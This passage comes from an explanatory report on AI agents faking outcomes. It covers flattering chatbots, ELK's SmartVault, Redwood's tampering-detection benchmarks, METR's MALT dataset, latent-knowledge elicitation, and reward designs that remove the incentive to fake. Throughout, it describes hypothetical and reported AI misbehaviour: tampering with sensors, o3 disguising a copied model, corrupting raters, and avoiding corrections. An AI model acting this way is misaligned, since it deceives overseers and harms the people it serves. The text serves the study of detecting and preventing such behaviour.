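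People used the engaging voice longest, for 6.16 minutes a day compared with 4.35 for text. After adjusting for time spent, its users ended up slightly less lonely than text users, by 0.03 points on a scale from 1 to 4, and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot, by 0.11 points on a scale from 1 to 5. For the neutral voice, the differences were 0.04 and 0.07. So the most-used design did not have the worst outcomes, although the advantages of voice faded with heavy use.

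People who used the chatbot longer each day were lonelier at the end of the trial (regression coefficient 0.03), socialised less (−0.05) and depended more on the chatbot (0.10), even after adjustment for their starting levels. But the researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use, and people who were becoming lonelier may have turned to the chatbot more. Participants as a whole became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether the chatbot caused either change.

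*Living with AI Companions* (2026) found a similar pattern among people who kept using social chatbots. More intense use predicted lower well-being later, with a direct coefficient of −0.11 and an indirect one of −0.02 through less time with people in person. When use was measured by whether people described using the chatbot for companionship, the direct coefficient was −0.07 and not statistically significant. These results are also correlations, so they don't show which way the influence runs.

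Other trials have looked at advice and relationships. *Tailored to you* (2026) reports on *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*, a trial by Luettgau and colleagues in which people said they had followed an AI system's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. *Tailored to you* also cites evidence that people follow moral advice less often when the system justifies it badly. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared chatbots that sought a relationship with the user with chatbots that avoided one, over 20 sessions. Ibrahim and colleagues cite both trials as consistent with their own finding of no difference in emotional well-being.

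None of these trials trained a chatbot on its users' approval and then measured how the users fared. They support a narrower argument that users approve more of chatbots that flatter them, and that flattery brings small harms or no lasting benefit. The evidence for the first claim is stronger. Cheng and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues both found this preference in randomised experiments, while the effects on welfare are smaller and depend on which measure the researchers chose.

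### Looking for a more trustworthy signal

Social media companies face the same problem with clicks, which show that something caught a person's attention but not that it did them any good. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) treats value as a hidden variable that a designer has to infer from behaviour. The designer decides what counts as value, builds a statistical model that links it to what people do, and checks whether the estimates make sense. The paper applies this approach to millions of Twitter users.

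Such an inference needs a starting point, because clicks alone don't reveal how clicks relate to value. An *anchor* is a signal whose relationship to value the designer has better reason to trust. For example, suppose a chatbot has a button marked "This wasted my time". People who got nothing from a conversation press it 10% of the time, and people who benefited never press it. Then

P(no benefit | behaviour) = P(button pressed | behaviour) / 0.10.

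The button can be useful even when 90% of dissatisfied users ignore it. If people press it after 4% of long conversations and 2% of short ones, then 40% of the long conversations and 20% of the short ones were of no benefit. The anchor therefore favours the short conversations, whereas a reward for time spent would favour the long ones.

The calculation assumes that people who got no benefit are equally likely to press the button whatever else happened in the conversation. Flattery could make them less likely to press it. If half of flattering conversations give the user no benefit, but only 2% of those users press the button, the observed rate is 1% and the formula estimates that 10% of the conversations gave no benefit instead of 50%. An agent trained to avoid button presses would have an incentive to cause this error. The designer also has to estimate the 10% press rate among people who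 got no benefit from another source, such as interviews with a random sample of users.

Asking people later might be a better way to measure whether they are better off, and OpenAI's plan to emphasise long-term satisfaction is a step towards that. But delay alone may not be enough. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants felt increasingly understood by the flattering chatbot over the three weeks. A question about satisfaction at the end would probably have favoured that chatbot too, though a question about relationships with other people might not have.

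### When approval is the best measure available

For many requests, approval is a fairly good guide to whether a response helped the user. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula can see whether it works, and the user is the best judge of whether a joke was funny. OpenAI still considered user ratings useful after the GPT-4o episode, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Feeling understood also has some value in itself.

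The alternative is for someone else to decide what is good for the user. But a developer may be wrong about what a person needs, and an agent that can override people's wishes for their own good has an excuse for manipulating them. The written reasoning of the models that Williams and colleagues trained on approval already contained this excuse.

The strength of the training also matters. Marklund and colleagues argue for gentle optimisation, which suggests that even a crude measure can improve a system if the designer doesn't optimise for it too strongly. OpenAI's account is consistent with this, since flattery became a problem when a new signal and other changes weakened the signal that had restrained it. But nobody has published a safe weight for user approval, and it would probably differ between help with spreadsheet formulas and advice about a marriage.

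Designers can also use approval ratings to look for problems without using them as a reward. In the two days after releasing the new GPT-4o, OpenAI monitored user feedback among other signals and recognised that the model was behaving badly. Someone still has to read the conversations behind the ratings, because a bad rating can be misleading too. In the booking experiment, the simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant honestly told them about an error.

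## Can a model be trained to detect faked outcomes?

Someone who reads the conversations behind a set of ratings can judge only what those conversations contain, but the system that fakes an outcome may have more information. Suppose the household robot plans to feed last Christmas's footage into the video line one evening in March. To choose this plan, it has to predict what the video will show, and it can predict Christmas scenes in March only by taking into account that the recording will be playing. The system therefore contains information that the video is faked, and designers might be able to train a detector to find it.

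In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a paper from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out this hope and looked for ways it could fail. *Latent knowledge* is their term for facts that a model uses in its predictions but doesn't report.

### The diamond in the vault

Their example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. It has a camera and a great deal of machinery that people can't operate well themselves, so an AI system runs it in three steps:

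1. A predictor takes the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
2. A second model, trained on human evaluations, scores the predicted video.
3. A search procedure tries many sequences of actions and carries out the one with the best score.

Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people judge them by the predicted video. If a plan lets a thief take the diamond while a doctored camera still shows it in place, that plan will score as well as one that protects the diamond.

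The predictor predicts the video correctly in both cases. If it predicts that a diamond will appear on screen because someone will tamper with the camera, its computation must somehow take the tampering into account. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered giving the predictor a second output, the *reporter*, which uses the same internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" If the reporter honestly answered "no", people could reject the plan even if nobody understood how the tampering worked.

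### Two reporters with the same training score

People can train the reporter only on questions they can answer themselves. For instance, they might let a weak AI system run the vault, so that any tampering is obvious. They would then have to hope the reporter keeps answering honestly when the plans become harder to follow.

At least two reporters would perform perfectly in this training. A *direct translator* puts the predictor's information into words. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator looks up where the diamond is. A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and reports that.

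| Case | Diamond in the room? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: nothing happens | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Training: clumsy tampering | No | "No" | "No" |
| Later: tampering that no person could notice | No | "No" | "Yes" |

As with Yudkowsky's smiley faces, the labels fit two concepts, and mistakes in the labels make the problem worse. Suppose people label 10,000 cases and get 100 wrong because the video misled them. The human simulator reproduces those mistakes and scores 100%, while the direct translator scores 99%, so training favours the human simulator. The search procedure would then keep choosing plans that fool people, and the reporter would wrongly confirm that the outcomes were good.

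### Two remedies and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues tested remedies through a game in which one side proposes a training method and the other describes a possible case where it fails. To keep the cases simple, they assumed that the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net, a network of facts linked by probabilities.

One proposal is to have a person operate the vault and try to fool an observer. The operator, who knows what really happened, then supplies the labels. Suppose a person could think of 100 flaws in the camera's software. The operator exploits flaw 9, while the observer considers flaws 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer answers that the diamond is safe, which the operator's label marks as a mistake, while the direct translator answers correctly.

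The counterexample is a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer who checks all 100 flaws. It gets a perfect training score because it catches every trick a human operator can devise. But the predictor may have learned something that no person knows, such as a property of transistors that allows an innocent-looking action to corrupt the camera's memory. If the vault's AI system uses that trick, even the most thorough human observer would believe the diamond was safe, so the reporter would answer that it was.

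Another proposal is to penalise a reporter for relying on results that the predictor computes late. The predictor has to work out what happens in the room before it can work out the video. A direct translator needs only the facts about the room, so the penalty should affect it less than a human simulator, which needs the finished video.

In the counterexample to this, a robber first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and later steals the diamond only if nobody can notice. When the tampering happens, the predictor has not yet predicted whether the theft will happen, but it can already predict that people will believe the diamond is safe. A reporter could save time by answering "yes" as soon as it establishes either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. The penalty would then favour this reporter over the direct translator, which has to wait for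 the prediction about the theft.

These counterexamples are hypothetical. Christiano and colleagues rejected a method if they could find any plausible case in which it failed, because they wanted one that would still work for systems much more capable than people. Christiano put the chance that such a method exists at about 50%. A designer who would accept a method that usually works needs experiments rather than counterexamples.

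### Trusted and untrusted data

Redwood Research ran the first experiments of this kind two years later. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) studied cases in which several measurements all indicate a good outcome that did not occur. They built four datasets and tested whether a language model trained to predict the measurements could also learn to identify faked ones. The models were small, with 350 million to 7 billion parameters.

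Each example consists of a text, several yes-or-no measurements, and a true answer that the detection methods never receive. The examples fall into two sets:

- In the *trusted* set, the cases are simple enough for people to rule out tampering, and every measurement agrees with the truth.
- In the *untrusted* set, the cases are more varied, and the measurements are sometimes wrong without anyone knowing which ones.

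A case where all the measurements indicate success is a *real positive* if the success occurred and a *fake positive* if it didn't. The researchers scored each method by its AUC, which here is the chance that it ranks a real positive above a fake one. This score excludes cases where any measurement indicates failure, because an agent rewarded for success has no reason to fake those.

An agent might start by imitating people, who understand what it is doing, and those cases would form the trusted set. As it then trains for higher reward, its actions would become harder to follow, and all cases from the start of that training would be untrusted.

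### One vault program

The simplest dataset represents the SmartVault as short Python programs. Each program creates a vault, which is a list containing one diamond, and then runs code for a protector and a robber. It ends by taking three measurements: the greatest shine of any object in the vault, the greatest hardness of any object, and a printed list of the contents. A diamond has a shine and hardness of 5, so the measurements indicate success if both numbers are 5 and the word "Diamond" appears in the printed list.

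The table follows one fake positive, with the result that each measurement would give at every stage.

| Step | In the vault | Shine | Hardness | Printed list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Diamond | 5 | 5 | Diamond |
| Protector puts a hard rock in front of the diamond | Rock, diamond | 5 | 5 | Rock, diamond |
| Protector makes the shine function always return 5 | Rock, diamond | 5 | 5 | Rock, diamond |
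| Protector makes the printout always show one diamond | Rock, diamond | 5 | 5 | Diamond |
| Robber takes the last object | Rock | 5 | 5 | Diamond |

All three measurements indicate success, although only a rock is left. The hardness measurement is accurate, because the rock is as hard as measured. In a similar real positive, the protector puts shiny glass behind the diamond and the robber takes the glass.

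Roger and colleagues wrote 29 templates for easy actions, which never produce a fake positive, and 76 for hard ones. The trusted set contains 5,000 programs built only from easy actions. The untrusted set contains 20,000 programs built from both kinds. Of these 20,000, 40% are real positives, 10% are fake positives, and 15% have measurements that disagree with one another. The researchers made eight versions of the dataset, each leaving out a different quarter of the hard actions.

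### The other three datasets

The remaining datasets replace the vault with tasks involving stories, edited text and ordinary programs.

| Dataset | Question | Measurements | Source of fake positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Will the AI in the story reach its profit target? | What an auditor finds on the bank's website, by telephone and in the transaction records | The AI plans to forge the website, imitate voices and invent records |
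| Text properties | Does a text meet the last condition on a list? | Whether a rewritten version contains positive emotions, a prediction and a film reference | Other conditions on the list lead to similar changes |
| Function correctness | Does a program do what its description asks? | The results of 5 to 10 tests | The tests miss the error |

An example of the last kind of fake is a function that should add two numbers but instead doubles the first. It passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4, but would fail on 1 + 2.

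GPT-4 wrote the stories, which end before anyone carries out the plan. It also predicted what the auditor would find and whether the AI would make money, so the dataset's "true" outcomes are GPT-4's opinions. The researchers deliberately made the stories confusing by having some honest plans use hacking or forgery to make money, and by having outsiders in some stories try to make a successful AI look like a failure.

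### Three ways to look for fakes

All three methods start from a language model trained to predict the measurements on both trusted and untrusted cases. As the model reads a text, it produces a long list of numbers, called its internal state. Two of the methods leave the model unchanged and train a small classifier, called a probe, on this state.

**Probing for inconsistent measurements** uses the cases in which tampering failed. The researchers collect the untrusted cases whose measurements disagree and train a probe to distinguish them from trusted cases, in which the measurements always agree. They apply the probe to the untrusted cases in which every measurement indicates success. If the model represents successful tampering much like failed tampering, the fakes will resemble the inconsistent cases more than the real successes do. *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, a post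 about the same study, claims only that this sometimes works.

**Probing after removing measurement information** starts from a different difficulty. On trusted data, a probe that learns "the diamond is there" and one that learns "all the measurements report success" give the same answers. The researchers therefore remove the information about the measurements from the internal state before they train the probe. They average the states of the untrusted cases in which every measurement reports success, average the rest, and take the difference between the two averages as a direction. If n is that direction scaled to length 1, each state z becomes

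z − (z · n) n.

A toy example with two numbers shows why this can work. Let the first number be 1 if all the measurements report success, and the second be 1 if the diamond is really there. A real positive is then (1, 1), a fake positive is (1, 0), and a plain failure is (0, 0). With one fake for every four real positives, as in the vault data, the average positive is (1, 0.8). Removing the direction from (0, 0) to (1, 0.8) leaves only each state's position across that line, which is proportional to the second number minus 0.8 times the first:

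- real positive: 0.2
- plain failure: 0
- fake positive: −0.8.

A probe trained on the trusted cases learns that higher numbers mean success, so it ranks the fakes below everything else. But if only 1 positive in 100 were fake, a real positive would have a value of 0.01, and the probe would have very little to learn from. Consistent with this, the method outperformed the others on the vault programs when fakes were common compared with real positives.

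**Exclusion fine-tuning** retrains the model itself. The model predicts each measurement separately and also makes an overall prediction of whether all of them will report success. The researchers train the separate predictions on every case, but they train the overall prediction without the untrusted cases in which every measurement is positive. In the vault, the model could predict success on all three measurements because the diamond is there or because someone has interfered with the measurements. Once the untrusted cases are excluded, the only positive examples left for the overall prediction are trusted cases, where the diamond is always there, so the prediction should come to depend on the diamond and not on signs of interference.

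That explanation is probably wrong. Roger and colleagues also trained the overall prediction alone, with the same exclusions, and it scored 0.90 on the vault programs. The full method scored 0.89, so the separate predictions apparently contributed nothing.

### How well the methods worked

To set a ceiling for the methods' scores, the researchers trained a probe on the true answers withheld from those methods. They also tried two simple baselines. One trained a model on the trusted cases alone. The other used the model's ordinary prediction that all the measurements would show success, in case it was more confident about real positives than about faked ones.

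On the vault programs, four methods beat the baselines by a wide margin. Probing for inconsistent measurements scored 0.93, and training a probe to tell trusted positives from untrusted ones scored 0.91. According to the paper's summary of results, all four came close to the ceiling, but one passage in its results section contradicts this.

After ranking the cases, a designer must still choose a threshold for accepting or rejecting them. Roger and colleagues showed that the threshold can be set without the true answers. They fitted two bell curves to the scores of the positive cases, one for the fakes and one for the real successes, and chose a threshold meant to let 5% of the fakes through. With the two best probes, 3.8% and 3.5% got through.

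The methods also did about as well on vault programs that used kinds of actions missing from their training. They did about as well, too, when Roger and colleagues replaced Python's keywords and symbols with arbitrary letters. The researchers took this as a hint that the model relied mostly on patterns in the generated programs, not on its earlier knowledge of Python. Detectors that work on these programs may therefore depend on patterns that real tampering wouldn't have.

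Faked outcomes were harder to detect in the stories. Probing for inconsistent measurements did best but fell far short of the near-perfect ceiling. Probing after removing measurement information did somewhat worse. Exclusion fine-tuning and the baselines either failed to separate the fakes from the real successes or ranked the fakes higher.

The best method, a probe, failed on one variant of the stories. In this variant, the researchers added a passage to each text stating whether the auditor's findings would be inconsistent and whether there would be evidence of tampering. The probe had apparently learned to detect whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering instead of whether tampering had occurred, and these have opposite answers when a fake succeeds. This resembles the human simulator, since the detector had learned about the overseer's evidence and not about the facts. Retraining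 a whole model instead of a probe worked much better, with scores of up to 0.95.

On the text-property data, probing for inconsistent measurements clearly beat the baselines but stayed well below the ceiling. On function correctness, no method improved much on the baselines, and all stayed far below the ceiling. The models also predicted test results poorly, and a model that can't predict a measurement well may not contain the information a detector needs.

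Of the four datasets, the function data is the closest to a problem developers already face, so the failure there matters more than the success on the vault programs. Roger and colleagues couldn't tell whether their methods were at fault or the data lacked something that real tampering would have. All four datasets were fixed in advance, so no agent could adapt to the detectors.

### Traces of failed tampering

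The function data may lack the evidence that failed attempts at tampering leave behind. Suppose two cameras watch the diamond and an agent hacks only one of them. One camera then shows a diamond and the other an empty stand, which is hard to explain without tampering. When an honest attempt to protect the diamond fails, both cameras show an empty stand. Roger and colleagues suggested that any tampering strategy will often produce contradictions when carried out badly, while an honest strategy would not. Those contradictions supply labelled examples of tampering, even though nobody can label the successful fakes.

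The argument applies fairly well to the vault programs and the stories, where measurements rarely disagree for innocent reasons, but not to ordinary programs. A function that passes four tests and fails the fifth probably just contains a mistake, so disagreement between the tests is weak evidence of deception.

The researchers also suggested looking at why measurements agree. In an honest case, the shine, the hardness and the printed list all indicate success because there is a diamond in the vault. In the fake case above, each indicates success for a different reason. A model that predicts all three may compute its predictions differently in the two cases, and exclusion fine-tuning was a first attempt to exploit that difference.

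*Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* compares tampering detection with the broader problem of training a strong model on labels from a weaker supervisor. It argues that tampering detection is more likely to succeed, though a solution to the broader problem would be more valuable.

### When extra sensors help

Faking leaves these traces only when there is more than one measurement, or a single rich one, such as a video, that can contradict itself. The table uses an invented example to show how much each extra sensor adds. Suppose an agent tries to fake every sensor in a house, and success with one doesn't affect its chance with the others. The table gives the chance that it fakes all of them, and the chance that it fakes only some, which leaves a contradiction.

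| Success rate per sensor | Number of sensors | All fooled | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 | 51% | 48% |
| 80% | 10 | 11% | 89% |
| 99% | 3 | 97% | 3% |
| 99% | 10 | 90% | 10% |

When an agent is clumsy, adding sensors makes more of its fakes fail, and the failed fakes give a detector more examples to learn from. A skilled agent leaves few such examples, and Roger and colleagues pointed out that training makes the shortage worse because it rewards an agent for avoiding contradictions between sensors. They suggested that people could create examples of partial tampering themselves, which should be easier than fooling every sensor at once.

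The table assumes that the sensors fail independently. If they all report through one computer, a robot that controls it leaves no contradictions to learn from. Sensors help most when they use separate equipment and measure different consequences of the same fact.

The measurements must also be reliable when nobody tampers with them. This is a serious obstacle to measuring well-being, because a camera and a microphone may both indicate that a resident is cheerful when the resident is only being polite. Designers would also have trouble assembling a trusted set, because they would need homes where they could be sure that every measurement matched how people were really doing. The approach is better suited to concrete facts, such as whether a resident took a medicine or left the house that day.

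Roger and colleagues noted two further limits. Overseers usually have to judge an action soon after it happens, perhaps within a week, so sensors can't register consequences that take years to appear. This kind of detector may also confuse the robot's own tampering with someone else's. If the robot stops a teenager from blocking a camera, it protects the measurement, but the record could look much as if the robot had interfered with it.

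Christiano and colleagues also favoured many independent sensors, but did not want to depend on them. They thought the approach might fail if the system's plans were sophisticated enough. They also considered it dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that was supposed to guard it.

### Detectors since 2025

By 2025 AI agents were faking results on ordinary tasks, as o3 did when it disguised a copied model as a newly trained one. Developers increasingly used other AI systems as monitors to read agents' records and flag suspicious behaviour. These monitors had proved useful, but there was little public data for checking their accuracy, so METR created *MALT* (2025), a labelled dataset of 10,919 records of agents working on software and research tasks. The records cover 21 models and 403 tasks, and METR released 7,179 of them to the public. Because they come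 from real agents at work, they are more realistic than vault programs built from templates.

Other researchers have tried to extract information that a model withholds. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained 20 versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B to play a guessing game. Each version gave hints about a secret word but never used it or confirmed a correct guess. The word never appeared in the training conversations, so the model had to infer it from the hints.

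They then tried to recover the word from the models' answers and internal states. One method, the *logit lens*, converts a model's state partway through its computation into probabilities for the next word. Another, a *sparse autoencoder*, breaks the state into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts. The table gives the share of models for which each method found the word in at least one of ten attempts.

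| Method | Uses internal states? | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | No | 0% |
| Prompts designed to trick the model | No | 17.5% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, after three turns of play | No | 70% |
| Having another model guess from the hints | No | 95% |
| Logit lens, one guess per attempt | Yes | 35% |
| Logit lens, five guesses per attempt | Yes | 75% |
| Sparse autoencoder, five guesses per attempt | Yes | 55% |

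The internal methods worked far better than direct questions, but a second model that only read the hints did better than all of them. Cywiński and colleagues didn't expect this result to carry over to harder cases, because a model with a hidden aim wouldn't give hints about it. They called the study a proof of concept. A single secret word is also much easier to find than a fact about what happened in a room.

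In one type of lie detector test, police show a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and look for a stronger reaction to it. Dingeto (2026) adapted this method in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*. The model reads a multiple-choice question, and Dingeto records its internal state at the end of each option. For each question the model answered correctly when it had no reason to hide anything, Dingeto subtracts the average state for the wrong options from the state for the right one, then averages these differences across questions to get a direction w. For a new question, the method picks the option whose state x has the largest x · w.

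Dingeto told eight models to give wrong answers to questions they could answer. The method identified the right option with a balanced accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87, compared with 0.25 for guessing. On questions the models couldn't answer, its accuracy was only 0.28 to 0.40. It reached 0.85 on a model trained to underperform unless it received a certain trigger. When developers had instead used training to remove the knowledge, accuracy fell to the level for questions the models couldn't answer. The method can therefore help distinguish a model that hides an answer from one that no longer has it.

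The direction also appears to affect what the model does. When Dingeto added it to the state for a wrong option, Gemma 2 chose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. Dingeto cautions that a model trained to hide what it recognises can defeat the method, and in general, training a system against a detector can weaken the detector.

Asking a model about its own honesty seems less promising. Dingeto cites 2026 work by Hopkins and colleagues, who found that detectors based on a model's reports about its own deception generalise poorly from one kind of deception to another.

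Neither the guessing game nor the multiple-choice test involved faked measurements. Dingeto's questions had answers people already knew, and he found the direction w from questions the model had answered correctly. On such questions, the true answer and the answer an informed person would believe are the same, so we can't tell from the results which one the method detects. To tell them apart, researchers would need cases where a well-informed observer is wrong but the experimenter can still check the facts. A vault program could provide such a case, because the experimenter can run the code and look for the diamond.

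## Can rewards be designed so that faking gains nothing?

Training an agent against a detector rewards the agent for producing fakes that the detector misses. Designers can also change what the agent maximises, so that even an undetected fake earns it no reward.

### Scoring the whole record

The household robot's reward model scores the latest footage, so it can't tell a cheerful evening from a photograph of one. A *history-based* reward scores everything the agent has observed and done since the start:

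Rₜ = R(O₁, A₁, …, Oₜ, Aₜ),

where O is the observation and A the action at each step. If the robot hung the photograph in front of the lens, the record includes the movements it made to do so. The reward function can then give a low score even if the picture is perfect.

Everitt and colleagues showed that a suitable reward of this kind exists whenever some deterministic policy, one that always takes the same action after the same history, reliably does the task. The record shows whether each action matches that policy, so a reward function can give 1 per step until an action differs, and 0 from that step on. An agent that departs from the policy to fake evidence gets no further reward.

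However, the designer must already know the right policy to write this function, and could install that policy instead. A useful reward function would accept any honest route to the goal and leave the agent to find a good one. It would also have to reject every fake, and even on a grid with four possible moves, there are 4¹², or about 16.8 million, sequences of 12 moves to tell apart. The proof also assumes that a reliable policy is available, and nobody has one for making the lives of a household's members go well.

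### Scoring what the agent believes

Hibbard's proposal of 2012, which defined an agent's values in terms of its learned model of the world, doesn't require the designer to know the right policy. In the version that Everitt and colleagues analysed, the agent has a predictive model that uses past observations and actions to predict future observations. The model summarises the past in a *belief state* B, such as a list of probabilities for the possible states of the world. A *belief-based* reward scores this summary:

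Rₜ = R(Bₜ).

Suppose the robot estimates a 30% chance that the residents are content this evening. If it fed last Christmas's footage into the video line, a model that scores footage would give a high score, but the robot's own estimate would stay at 30% because it takes into account where the footage came from. If cooking dinner would raise the estimate to 60%, a reward equal to the estimate would be higher for cooking dinner than for replaying the footage.

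The table compares these rewards on the rocks-and-diamonds grid, where the agent can either push a real diamond to the goal area or cover its view with fake ones. It lists the reward per step after the agent completes each plan.

| Plan | Reward for the latest observation | History-based reward | Belief-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the diamond straight to the goal and stop | 1 | 1 | 1 |
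| Wander about first, then push the diamond to the goal | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cover the view with four fakes and walk to the goal | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The history-based column uses Everitt and colleagues' example, which rewards only an agent that steps up, steps right and then stops. The belief-based column assumes a reward function that counts the diamonds the agent believes are in the goal area.

Training encourages the agent's model to keep track of the real diamond behind the fakes, because an attempt to add a fifth fake clears the view, and a model that had lost track of the diamond would then predict the wrong picture. If the fakes were permanent, the model could predict every later picture without tracking the diamond. This limit is serious for well-being, because training a model to predict footage encourages it to represent a resident's loneliness only if the loneliness might eventually change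 what a camera shows.

The reward function must also interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. One model might represent 90% confidence that the diamond is in the goal area as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model might represent it as (0.1, 0.9). A fixed reward function that takes the first number as the probability of success would encourage the opposite behaviour after retraining. An agent that foresees this may try to prevent the retraining. Everitt and colleagues showed that an agent does not have this goal if it plans as though it would always use its present model, provided that the reward function stays fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

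Even then, the agent can look for belief states that the reward function misreads, so a belief-based reward is only as reliable as the available methods for reading a model's knowledge. The reporter that Christiano, Cotra and Xu wanted for their diamond vault would solve this problem. Everitt and colleagues derived their results by argument and left tests on trained agents for later.

### Corrupting the ratings

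An agent whose reward model keeps learning can also influence the data that trains it. Everitt and Hutter considered an agent that simulates the history h each plan would produce, including the ratings people would give along the way. Write RP(h | d) for the score that the reward model gives to h after training on data d. They defined three reward functions:

stationary: RP(h | data so far)
dynamic: RP(h | data so far and the plan's future ratings)
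counterfactual: Σ P(d̃ | default policy) RP(h | d̃).

The counterfactual function averages over the ratings d̃ that people would have given if the agent had followed a fixed default policy from the start. It estimates those ratings using everything the agent has learned.

In a hypothetical case, a relative rates the robot's evenings, and the robot could keep the relative slightly drunk. The default policy only asks for a rating once a week.

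| Plan for the next month | Stationary | Dynamic | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look after the residents | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Leave the television on and keep the relative drunk | 3 | 9 | 2 |

The dynamic function favours the second plan because drunken ratings would train the reward model to give television a high reward. The other two functions are unaffected by those ratings, so the robot gains nothing by arranging them.

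The stationary function has drawbacks of its own. Each new batch of ratings changes the agent's goal, so the agent may keep abandoning its plans. Everitt and Hutter compared it to a person who makes dentist appointments and always cancels them at the last moment. An agent that foresees these changes has a reason to stop the ratings, for instance by incapacitating the raters. Everitt and Hutter therefore recommended the stationary function only for agents that ignore the effect of later training on their own behaviour.

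In a second version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the reward function at first rewards rocks by mistake, and the agent can get it corrected by visiting a user. According to Everitt and colleagues, an optimal agent that judges plans by its present reward function will avoid the user and gather rocks if it considers how the correction would change its later actions. If it ignores that effect, it won't avoid the user and will end up gathering diamonds as intended.

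But an agent that ignores future corrections can do harm before they arrive. Everitt and Hutter imagined an agent that knows people object to stealing, although its reward model hasn't learned this yet. With a stationary function, it would probably steal until someone corrected it. A dynamic function could prevent the theft, because the agent would foresee the correction.

Making the reward model part of the agent's own Bayesian beliefs is one way to keep this advantage without the incentive to corrupt ratings. A Bayesian agent can't plan to move its beliefs in a chosen direction. Suppose it thinks there is a 40% chance that the residents prefer quiet evenings, and expects a question to raise this to 70% or lower it to 10% with equal probability, which still averages 40%. Similarly, if it already knows that a drunk relative will praise television, hearing the praise won't change its beliefs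 about television.

This works only if the designer gives the agent the right model of how ratings depend on people's preferences. Everitt and colleagues pointed out that the usual model, in which people act roughly rationally, doesn't describe data that an agent has corrupted. Full Bayesian reasoning also usually takes too much computation to be practical.

Everitt and Hutter proposed a corruption test for systems with a separate reward model. A plan passes only if the reward model's expected future beliefs equal its present ones. But the test can rule out every plan if the agent can perfectly predict what the reward model will learn.

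The counterfactual function avoids the incentive to corrupt ratings and gives the agent a stable goal. But the agent has to simulate a second history and retrain the reward model on it. It also can't ask for the information it needs, since only ratings under the default policy count. A robot whose default policy never enters the bedroom may learn little about what a sick resident wants there.

None of these functions fully prevents accidental corruption. If the robot once spills wine into the relative's tea and gets a better rating, the reward model may learn that spilling wine is good. Everitt and Hutter rely on decoupled feedback to expose such errors. Their designs also require the agent to judge simulated plans with its reward function, because an agent that maximises the incoming reward signal could overwrite that signal.

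### Can the agent steer what it learns?

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, gave a general account of when an agent can manipulate its reward learning. They called a learning process *unriggable* if the agent can't change the reward function it expects to learn, whatever policy it follows. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not alter:

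P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h).

Here μ is a possible environment and h is the agent's history. The agent's actions can affect which environment it considers likely, but not which reward function belongs to each environment.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes still allow manipulation. In one example, a coin decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it earns reward if its side loses. Either way, it has a 50% chance of being rewarded for a white win, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still reverse the rule, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

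They also ran an experiment on a grid of 12 squares. The agent can collect money, worth 10 if its proper career is banking, or a stethoscope, worth 1 if its proper career is medicine. Each move costs 0.1. The agent learns its career from the first parent it visits, and the father is closer than the mother. If it visits neither parent, it gives each career a probability of one half.

The counterfactual agent instead used the answer it would have received by going straight to the mother. Armstrong and colleagues treated her answer as correct. They trained each agent 1,000 times with Q-learning. The table gives the value of the best policy each agent learned.

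| What the parents would answer | What the ordinary agent learned to do | Value by its own measure | True value | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother: banker; father: doctor | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both: doctor | Ask nobody and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Ask the father and follow his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
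| Both banker or both doctor, equally likely | Ask the father and follow his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the second row, the agent avoids a question because it expects the answer to lower its reward. A household robot might avoid asking whether a resident wants to see a doctor if a "yes" would replace an easy goal with a hard one. In the first row, the ordinary agent makes a pointless trip to get an answer it already has. The counterfactual agent earns more because it skips the trip.

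Armstrong and colleagues showed that their counterfactual construction can make any reward-learning process uninfluenceable. They compared it to telling an agent to maximise the reward that people would have written in an envelope if they had never switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but that message is not evidence of what people would have written.

The designer has to settle much in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". Armstrong and colleagues warned that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, so a household that wants to be able to change its mind about the robot's goals has to give up some of this protection. Uninfluenceable learning also leaves the agent with a reason to gather information, and Everitt and colleagues noted that the agent might forcefully interrogate its user.

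### Feedback stored in movable blocks

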